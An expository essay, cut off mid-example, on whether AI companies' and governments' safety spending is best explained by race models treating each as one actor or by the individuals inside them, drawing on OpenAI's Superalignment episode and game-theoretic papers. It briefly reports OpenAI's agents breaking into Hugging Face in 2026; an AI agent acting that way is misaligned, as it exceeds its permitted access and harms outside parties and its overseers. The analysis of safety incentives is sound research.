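# Who decides how much AI companies and governments invest in safety: single-actor and individual-level explanations

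## The decision to be explained and the people who take part in it

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, decide how much to spend on making those models less dangerous, and governments decide how much safety to pay for or demand. Social scientists and philosophers disagree about how to explain such decisions. Economists who model AI competition usually treat a company as having one set of beliefs and making one choice. Critics answer that a company is many people with different beliefs, and that the outcome depends on which of them get their way. The disagreement is much older than AI, but it matters here because anyone who wants more safety spending needs to know whether to try to change the competitive situation, persuade the chief executive or change the company's internal rules.

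A promise OpenAI made in July 2023 illustrates the difficulty. The company set up a team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models.) OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never got close to that share. In a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

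OpenAI may have revised its plans as an organisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the criticism by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theory about future ones. Alternatively, some people in the company may have prevailed over others. Kahn's sources said that executives kept turning down the team's requests for chips, and that the team lost its only influential advocate when the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, stopped working at the company after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Another possibility is that nobody had settled what the promise meant. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

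### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment here means the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the risk of harm from its models. Developers use computing power to run safety experiments and to monitor models while they work. Staff time includes the work of safety researchers (the Superalignment team had about 25 people at the end) and the hours that other employees spend answering their questions. Testing takes both computing power and calendar time. Safety investment also includes security, such as isolating the environments in which models run and limiting what the models can access.

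Delay is the easiest part of safety investment to overlook, because it isn't recorded as spending. OpenAI stopped one stage of training for its Astra model for at least two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company later said that pausing work on its most capable models had hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first large stage of training for its next models by six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted this.

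No company publishes a single figure for all this that outsiders could compare with a rival's. One reason is that weeks, people and chips can only be added together once each has a monetary value, and the cost of a week's delay depends on what competitors do in that week. Even figures in the same unit can mislead. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system would add about 20% in compute, a figure that resembles the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* pointed out that this was 20% on top of the model activity the system monitors, so it is little guide to the share of OpenAI's chips or budget that goes to safety.

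It is also hard to say which work counts as safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a company's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The shares in the reference case are 50%, 5% and 45%, but the 5% is an assumption, not a measurement. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count chips, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and honest safety work can make a model more capable. Anthropic describes its own compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use.

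Reorganisations similarly make safety staff harder to count. After Superalignment's leaders quit, OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm, a change that Holmes defended, with reservations, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Safety work may or may not have shrunk as a result. Estimates of spending also depend on whether they include money that goes outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on society's resilience to AI. Including that pledge makes OpenAI's spending look very different.

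The companies themselves have incomplete information. OpenAI has complained that it must make costly safety choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

### Who can start, block or slow it

Formal authority begins with the board, which normally appoints and removes the chief executive. Removing the chief executive is an imprecise way to change how many chips a team gets. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors involved left. Anthropic divides power differently. A trust with five financially disinterested trustees elects most of the directors, while the seven founders control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger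 Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A chief executive can start almost anything, including a public pledge, a pause in training or a later release date, but needs other people to carry it out. In September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. In November the company signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the pledge. The published terms don't show whether Altman changed his mind or colleagues narrowed the offer,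 which leaves a smaller version of the puzzle from 2023.

Research leads' power is less visible, because they can refuse a team's request for compute without a vote or an announcement, and they probably use it more often. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the Superalignment team when its requests had been refused, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

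Safety teams can propose research, run tests and raise alarms. How much they can delay depends largely on the rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning, a major form of training, for every model at or above a certain capability, so that part of the safety budget should no longer depend on someone arguing for it successfully each quarter. Taking a concern outside the company is riskier. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Common Dreams relayed in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. A spokesperson said the researchers had broken company policy and the trust essential to the work, while critics called them whistleblowers.

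Engineers can decline a task or leave. Robert O'Callahan's team at Google was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and O'Callahan resigned because progress already seemed too fast. Mowshowitz quotes the resignation message in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. One departure presumably slows a chip project very little. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is the usual example of what employees can do together, but it restored a chief executive, and safety spending was not its stated aim.

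Policy staff and lobbyists rarely work on training runs. They work on laws and agreements that could set a safety minimum for every company, which they can promote, weaken or delay. Executives do some of this work themselves. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman have proposed common safety standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind. A commitment to a government can also change what a company does internally. OpenAI linked its agreements with the four evaluators to a commitment it had made under a White House accord.

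Investors help decide whether a company has money for chips, and they can punish it for an expensive delay by selling their shares. Their votes may have much less influence. The public can buy Anthropic shares with one vote each, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders can decide little by voting. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that they would have no voice in running the company.

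This list fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet and answers to executives who also run a search and advertising business.

### Three claims under one name

Methodological individualism is the view that social scientists should explain social outcomes by the actions, beliefs and incentives of individual people. The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the term in 1908, but the sociologist Max Weber worked out the doctrine, chiefly in *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber accepted everyday talk of states and corporations making plans, but in sociology he treated them as "solely the resultants and modes of organization of the particular acts of individual persons". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, his reason was that we understand an action by grasping its motive, and only individuals have motives. The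 view doesn't require people to be selfish or to form their goals in isolation, so it also covers a researcher who acts on a fear of AI absorbed from colleagues.

Later writers used the term for at least three different claims, and much of the argument comes from sliding between them.

One claim, about what exists, is that only people exist or act, and a company is nothing beyond them. The economist Ludwig von Mises said that the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal. Most philosophers accept some version of this claim, usually that facts about individuals fix all the social facts. Epstein argues in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* that even this version is false unless it is weakened to the claim that everything is physical. Either way, little follows about AI companies, because an economist can believe that OpenAI consists entirely of people and still find it useful to model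 OpenAI as one player.

Another claim is that explanations must mention people. Hodgson, in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* (2007), observes that hardly any social scientist would deny this if explanations can also include the relations between people, but he knows of no successful explanation that uses people alone. The OpenAI case supports his point. McGrew's messages telling others that they could not have some chips mattered because there was a post of vice president of research, a quarterly budget and a procedure for exceptions.

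The disputed claim is that the best explanation lies at the level of individuals. J. W. N. Watkins, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, called explanations that stop at social facts "half-way" and those that reach individuals "rock-bottom". On this view, "competition led to a smaller safety budget" is acceptable only until someone finds out who cut the budget and why. Methodological holists disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, nearly all of them want both kinds of explanation and deny only that individual-level explanations can always replace social ones. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological individualism and holism in political science*, offer a test for when an explanation has to cite the higher-level fact. It does if the pattern would persist even with different individuals, because a list of names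 and motives would miss what made the pattern stable. So if almost any set of executives would have refused Superalignment its chips, naming the ones who did adds little to the explanation.

The test is easy to misapply because individualists tend to count a job, such as chief executive, as a property of the person who holds it, while holists count it as part of the social structure. "Altman did it because chief executives must satisfy investors" can therefore pass for either kind of explanation. It is more useful to ask whether a different person in the same job would have acted differently.

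Explaining a decision also differs from predicting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the fall in American crime in the 1990s came entirely from there being fewer young men, the motives of particular criminals would add little to the explanation. Similarly, someone who knew in July 2023 only that chips were scarce and customers were paying for them might have predicted that Superalignment would get less than a fifth. They would have been right without knowing anything about McGrew or Sutskever, but they could not have told the team whose mind it needed to change. Detailed knowledge of the people involved is often less useful for prediction, because it makes sense of the outcome only once we know who won.

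Methodological individualism is a method of explanation and doesn't commit anyone to a political view. Weber and Schumpeter both insisted on separating the method from individualistic values. A person can trace every safety decision to named executives and still want heavy regulation of AI. Moral responsibility is also a separate question. California has sued OpenAI, the company, over its agents' conduct, and someone who explains decisions through individuals can consistently support the suit.

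### Where the positions part

Defenders of the single-actor model hold that the pressures on a company or government are strong enough for us to treat it as one decision-maker, whoever works there. Methodological individualists hold that how much it invests in safety depends on which executives, researchers, lobbyists and shareholders get their way. A third view is that an organisation can be a group agent, whose procedures give it fairly stable judgements and goals that may differ from its members'.

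These positions lead to different expectations on four points:

- Whether leaders matter. If a new chief executive facing the same rivals spends about as much on safety as the last one, the single-actor model gains. Individualists expect the figure to move. Believers in group agents expect it to move mainly when the newcomer changes how the organisation decides.

- Whether staff matter. A single-actor model can treat protests and resignations as one more cost that the company weighs. Individualists look for particular employees who turned a decision round. Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment with Sutskever, seems to have been betting on that possibility: Fortune (2024) quotes Leike's parting message, which told the remaining staff that they could "ship" a change of culture.

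- Whether outside money matters. Investors who all want growth would press every company in much the same direction, which suits a single-actor model. If a few donors or shareholders with unusual beliefs can shift a company or a law, one has to know who they are.

- Whether governments act as one. Models of rivalry between countries often assume that they do. An individualist would ask which officials, legislators and advisers won, and a believer in group agents would want to know if the state's procedures are coherent enough to give it a position at all.

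## The case for treating a company or government as one decision-maker

Economists who model a company as one decision-maker think that disagreements inside it rarely change the outcome, because a company that spends much more on safety than its rivals will fall behind. Game theory suits this view. An economist lists the players, what each can do and what each wants, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would want to change their own, given what the others are doing. If the equilibrium involves very little safety, anyone who wants more has to change the players, their options or their incentives.

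### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that economists of AI races still cite. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability score, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, since the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

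A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team can see every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by D. Let s be the leader's safety level. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − D, since it has to make up the gap by taking more risk. Its AI would then work with probability just under s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e when it does, an expected payoff of s(1 − e). So cutting safety in order to win pays only if

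s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. At that level, winning wouldn't compensate the follower for the extra risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result and reasoning, though they write Δ for the lead.

If the leader is ahead by D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The follower could win only by choosing safety below 0.2, for a payoff just under 0.2. Accepting defeat gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by winning. If e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The technology is the same, but the teams mind losing more. With e at 0.2 or below, the same lead would allow complete safety.

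Strictly, D/e is an upper limit on the safety level the leader can keep. The derivation assumes that the follower reacts to the leader's choice. If both choose at once and the follower takes no precautions, the leader can keep a safety level of only D. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, any level from 0.2 to 0.4 can therefore be an equilibrium (if the leader wins ties), and Armstrong and colleagues report the top of that range.

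To estimate the overall risk, they draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A low µ means cutting corners matters more than skill. With µ = 0.5 and e = 1, their formula gives an 83% chance of disaster for two teams and 92% for five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures are 75% and 90%. Better information raises the risk here, which surprised them.

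These results depend very little on the people in a team. The lead, the number of teams and the importance of skill are all features of the situation. Only e, how much a team minds a rival's victory, might depend on who is in charge, and a team whose members differ on this may not have a single e.

### What economists added in 2026

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, and only the race matters. Real companies keep adjusting to each other and also have customers. Three papers from 2026 include some of these features, and all still treat each company as one player.

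Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a rule that bound them all. In the main case, three identical companies each spend 5% of their compute on safety and choose a constant share of it to spend on making models more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

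Each company goes faster than is good for the industry, partly because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. It can also take the prize from the others by arriving first, though this gains the industry as a whole nothing. Gan measures this pressure by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the month must cut the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole race, by 0.0025. A racing company would need a cut of about 0.083, or 33 times as much, and the prize accounts for 0.075 of that.

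| | Compute for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures, all from Gan, aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would choose to put 50% of their compute into capability research. The exercise therefore shows how strong the incentive must be if companies race that fast and act rationally, not whether they race. The results also depend heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower that chance by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The prize would then explain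 about 44% of the gap on average, compared with 65% in the main case.

One of Gan's results complicates the case for governments requiring more safety spending. If every company must raise its safety share from 5% to 10% of compute, capability research rises from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 67.5%. With a 25% safety share, capability research takes the other 75% and the risk is still 54%. The same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%. The companies speed up because a month's delay prevents less harm once development is safer. In a related exercise, where safety research becomes more productive but its share doesn't grow, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the gain.

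The extreme case looks unrealistic, though, because shares of 25% and 75% leave no compute for customers. The companies in Gan's model accept this only because their payoffs don't include income from customers. A real company that needs that income presumably wouldn't, so the offset may well be smaller in practice.

Gan also calculates that if one of the three companies alone cut its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall by 18 percentage points to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Gan therefore expects little from voluntary pledges, and argues that the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race because it audits safety without limiting speed. Still, 18 points is a large reduction from one company's decision, so who makes that decision matters more than Gan's framework allows.

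Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about restraint. Writing after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow the frontier down, they asked when companies that care only about profit would do so without a government forcing them. In their model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, from zero to a maximum. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe sets a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate, g, a fraction of that maximum. When the more capable company gets ahead of the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

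The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. If it is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint isn't. If it is high, a leader does better by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never holds back, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. If it is in between, from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Here α is the rate at which a company's own capability raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the range is 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh's worked example has a hazard of 0.9, so the companies could end up either racing or holding back.

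In this middle range, the situation may not settle the decision, so who runs a company can matter even in a model that treats the company as one decision-maker. Both companies would be better off with restraint, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In the worked example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it earns if it races immediately. The parameters are only illustrative, but with a margin that small, the leader's trust in its rival, or some concern for the public, could easily change its decision. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if companies counted some of society's losses as their own.

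Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company's new models stay hidden for some time before release, it can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if this lag is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so information mainly lets close rivals see that cutting corners might win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a rival that speeds up by speeding up themselves, and they need information to do it. AI companies release models often and respond to each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's account of information probably fits them better.

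Profit can motivate investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies an AI company that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Because this would damage the agencies' reputations, they are willing to pay for extra safety training, either by doing it themselves or through a higher fee for a safer model, even though no player in this market cares about safety for its own sake.

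The AI company moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each business over fees, and the businesses add more training if they think the model needs it. How much safety they aim for depends on what accidents cost them. In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, where doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, a fourfold rise in that cost doubles the safety data they want. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The AI company may invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value its safety work creates. A legal minimum increases safety, but a very strict one could drive the AI company out of the market.

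Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which is a serious restriction. A travel agency has reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but much less reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would hit its competitors just as hard. Together, these models suggest that companies will readily fund the safety their customers notice and underfund the rest. That would make OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team unsurprising, since the team worked on controlling systems that nobody could yet buy.

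### People and language models playing companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100 units, but could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

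The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. People who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, or 1.8 times in a more detailed analysis of players who had just played safe.

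The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The researchers hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

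The results give some support to the single-actor model. A rival's actions predicted people's choices better than their own taste for risk did, as one would expect if the situation matters more than personality. But each company in the experiment was a single person, with no board, no research lead refusing chips and no colleagues who might resign. The experiment can't show that a real company reacts to a race as one person would, because its design assumes this. People in similar positions also kept making different choices. Those who chose Unsafe first tended to choose it more often later, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

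In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, a team that included both of the earlier experimenters, repeated the game with language models as the players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Individual people also varied much more than repeated runs of most of the models.

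The effect of falling behind depended on the model and on its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of rounds when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When Pham and colleagues told it to act for an executive at the high end of a risk-taking scale, it chose Unsafe in 50% of rounds when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

This is weak evidence against the idea that the rules of a race determine how players behave. Every model faced the same rules, but a language model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues examined one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got expected payoffs right 17% of the time. The models that played the races may have understood more than that, but their choices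 are still a poor guide to how incentives affect competent managers.

### Why leave the people out?

Economists defended this kind of simplification long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by whether its assumptions are realistic. His example was an expert billiard player, who doesn't solve equations before a shot. We can still predict the shot well by supposing that he does, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get roughly the same result some other way. (Evonomics quotes the passage in an article that attacks it.) Friedman scorned economists who tested theories by asking businessmen to explain their decisions, and compared this to asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long.

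Applied to AI, the argument is that a model in which executives care only about winning may correctly predict how many chips the safety team gets, even if the executives sincerely believe they are weighing safety against progress. The test of such a model is whether its predictions are right, so interviews with former staff about executives' motives wouldn't refute it. By this standard, there isn't yet much reason to trust AI race models. Gan's calculation, for example, assumes a certain amount of racing, so it can't count as a successful prediction of racing.

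Friedman's argument holds only if something makes managers who don't calculate behave as if they did. The economist Armen Alchian had offered an explanation in 1950. He argued that managers face too much uncertainty to maximise profits, but that the market removes companies that make losses, whatever their managers were trying to do. "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian* says the survivors will be companies whose managers came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design". *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) describes Alchian as a forerunner of behavioural economics, because he accepted that real companies aren't rational maximisers but still thought economists could model them as if they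 were.

In a group of ten AI companies, some might have cautious leaders and others reckless ones. If caution makes companies lose customers and investors, then after a few years most of the remaining companies will have reckless leaders, even if nobody has changed their mind. Someone who interviewed those leaders would hear sincere personal reasons for moving fast. Those reasons might be accurate, but selection would still explain why these leaders were the ones left to interview.

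In a related argument, the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn held in 1994 that rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour as the best way of pursuing given goals, works best where the situation leaves little choice. A company in a fiercely competitive market has to pursue profit or go out of business, so economists can predict a good deal about it without knowing anything about its managers' psychology. Consumers face much less of this pressure, and the theory predicts their purchases less well. On this view, the theory succeeds with companies because competition constrains them, whether or not it describes anyone's mind accurately.

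This is probably the best defence of the single-actor model, because it also indicates when to expect the model to fail. If two companies are about equally advanced, and either would lose its customers and funding if it paused for three months, it may hardly matter who runs them. A company with a long lead or a rich parent company has more choice, so we should expect its leaders' beliefs to affect its decisions. The formula from the 2013 model is consistent with this, since competition no longer forces the leader to give up any safety once D/e reaches 1.

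It's also the more useful defence for governments. Alchian's argument hardly applies to them, since states rarely collapse because they chose the wrong AI policy. But a government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage may feel it has very few options, whichever party is in power. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. They would extend only if the pressure were strong enough to override disagreements within each government.

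Some critics of the AI companies use the single-actor view to accuse them. They argue that an AI company fundamentally seeks power, and that its safety staff, policies and public commitments are superficial. The staff and executives may all be sincere, and no particular person or department has to want power for the company to seek it. In their account, the company pays for safety work as long as it's cheap. When a project threatens to take a large share of the compute or delay a profitable release, the company drops it or reinterprets its promises, and employees who can't accept this leave. They see Superalignment's failure to get its chips as a typical case.

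The argument would explain why companies full of worried people keep racing. Its weakness is that it's hard to prove wrong. If a company gives something up for safety, a supporter can always say that the sacrifice was too small to matter. Testing the claim would require deciding in advance how large a sacrifice would count against it. OpenAI's two-week halt in training and Anthropic's six-week delay might or might not qualify. At least one proponent has conceded that some events fit the argument badly, including the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

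People who defend working on safety inside the companies reply differently. They say the teams building more capable models object much more to losing time than to losing compute, so they will grumble about giving up 5% of the chips but fight a safety review that delays a release. If so, a safety team can do a great deal of work without serious resistance, because 5% is now a lot of compute. The critics answer that a safety team that never delays anything mostly provides good publicity. Both sides seem to agree that the conflict is over delay, which fits Gan's finding that extra safety spending does much less than a limit on speed.

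### Where the simplification runs into trouble

Arguments from competition work best for markets with many companies, where no single company can change the conditions the others face. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI. In Gan's calculations, one company's restraint lowers the risk for everyone by 18 percentage points, and going from two companies to three raises it by 22. Individuals can cause such changes. A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, so the number of competitors, which race models take as given, depends partly on personal decisions.

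Selection has also had little time to work. Alchian's criterion for survival is realised profit, but OpenAI and Anthropic relied mainly on investors' money for years, and Google DeepMind has Alphabet's financial backing. Companies in that position can survive several unprofitable decisions. Investors also select among companies, but they fund those that aren't yet profitable based on beliefs about the future, so survival may depend on what particular investors happen to believe. Selection could well become stronger as the companies come to depend more on customers and public shareholders, and the single-actor model would then fit better in a few years than it does now.

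The most basic problem with race models is that they assume the actors' goals without explaining them. Armstrong and colleagues choose a value for e, the enmity between teams, Gan assumes the size of the prize, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about their own profits. These choices have large effects. In the worked example, halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety, but the model doesn't explain why a team would have one value rather than the other. That matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, although Friedman could reply that a model only needs to predict correctly. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and following that advice requires knowing who in each company would need to agree.

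## The case for explaining the decision by individuals

Individualists try to explain how much a company minds losing, which the race models take as given. They also have more general arguments for studying the people in a company rather than the company as a whole.

### Why people?

Weber's reason, that only people have motives we can grasp, rests on a difference between behaviour and action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coughing is behaviour, but apologising for the cough is an action because the person means something by it. The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to wheat prices. Someone might notice that the price moves with the date of the first frost, but the pattern makes sense only once we know that frost shrinks the harvest and that buyers then bid against each other for the remaining wheat. Similarly, an analyst might find that AI companies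 shorten their tests whenever a rival announces a model. The correlation could be real and useful, but the analyst still wouldn't know whether managers feared losing customers or had concluded that their own caution no longer made any difference.

Watkins's reason was more about causes. In a passage quoted in Ylikoski's *Methodological Individualism* (2017), he contrasted superhuman forces with the view that people are the only "moving agents in history". On this view, laws, budgets and markets have effects only through what people do about them. If competitive pressure cut a test short, somebody felt the pressure and shortened the test. Popper likewise wrote that we should never be satisfied with explanations that cite "so-called 'collectives'". Lukes's *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (1968) quotes this line to criticise the doctrine.

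A critic can accept all of this and still ask why the explanation has to mention individuals. Ylikoski points out that an explanation's starting point has to be true, and that whether anyone has explained the starting point is a separate question. So Watkins's argument shows that an account of what individuals did exists, but not that the explanation has to include it.

The social theorist Jon Elster has a better argument, which is that leaving individuals out of an explanation leads to mistakes. Some Marxists claimed that capitalists keep a pool of workers unemployed to hold wages down. Employers as a group might benefit from this, but each employer does best by hiring while the others don't, so the shared benefit gives no single employer a reason to hold back. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI companies. Suppose that ten product teams would all gain if each gave up some chips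 for safety research. Each team gets only about a tenth of the benefit of its own contribution, so its leader would rather the other nine contributed. A company can therefore need the research and still not fund it. Someone with authority has to impose the contributions, and we need to know whether that person has any reason to.

Elster (2023), in *What's the Alternative?*, still calls methodological individualism "trivially true", but now presents it mainly as an instruction to look further into the individuals behind a group's decision. He accepts that scholars often have to treat a firm or a state as one agent, because too many people took part or the records are poor. He objects when they do this unnecessarily, as the political scientist Graham Allison had also done about governments. Institutions tend to present their decisions as unanimous afterwards, although the members nearly always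 fought over them. At the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, delegations voted as states, but historians have worked out how close the votes were within delegations. Few enough people decide on a frontier AI company's safety budget that researchers could attempt something similar, at least when those people leave emails or talk to reporters.

Elster also responds to List and Spiekermann, who test whether the outcome would have been the same with different people. He imagines a house of cards in a place with occasional gusts of wind. The house will certainly collapse, but he argues that only the particular gust and the order in which the cards fell explain the collapse that took place. Elster admits that his preference for this kind of explanation is partly aesthetic. That seems a weak defence here, because anyone deciding whether to build another house of cards in the same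 place would rather know about the wind in general.

### From pressure to people and back

The sociologist James Coleman (1990) gave a more practical reason for looking at individuals. In *Foundations of Social Theory*, he argued that anyone who wants to change a social system has to act on parts of it. Even a national law takes effect only through the officials who carry it out, and they may not do what the legislators expected. An explanation is therefore detailed enough when it tells us how to intervene. For some purposes it has to cover individuals, while for others it can treat companies as the actors.

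Coleman's scheme has three links: a social condition shapes people's beliefs, values and options, people act on them, and their actions combine into a new social outcome. Sociologists call the diagram "Coleman's boat" because its line goes down from society to individuals, along, and up again. His main example was Weber's thesis that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. On this account, Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, those values changed how they worked and traded, and their new habits helped to produce a capitalist economy. Coleman complained that Weber said almost nothing about the last link. Hard-working people don't make an economy just by being numerous, and Weber didn't explain how the positions of workers and employers came about or fitted together. Coleman found the same gap in theories that explain a revolution by adding up everyone's frustration.

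An invented case illustrates the scheme. A company has planned eight weeks of safety testing for a new model when a rival announces that it will release a similar model the following month.

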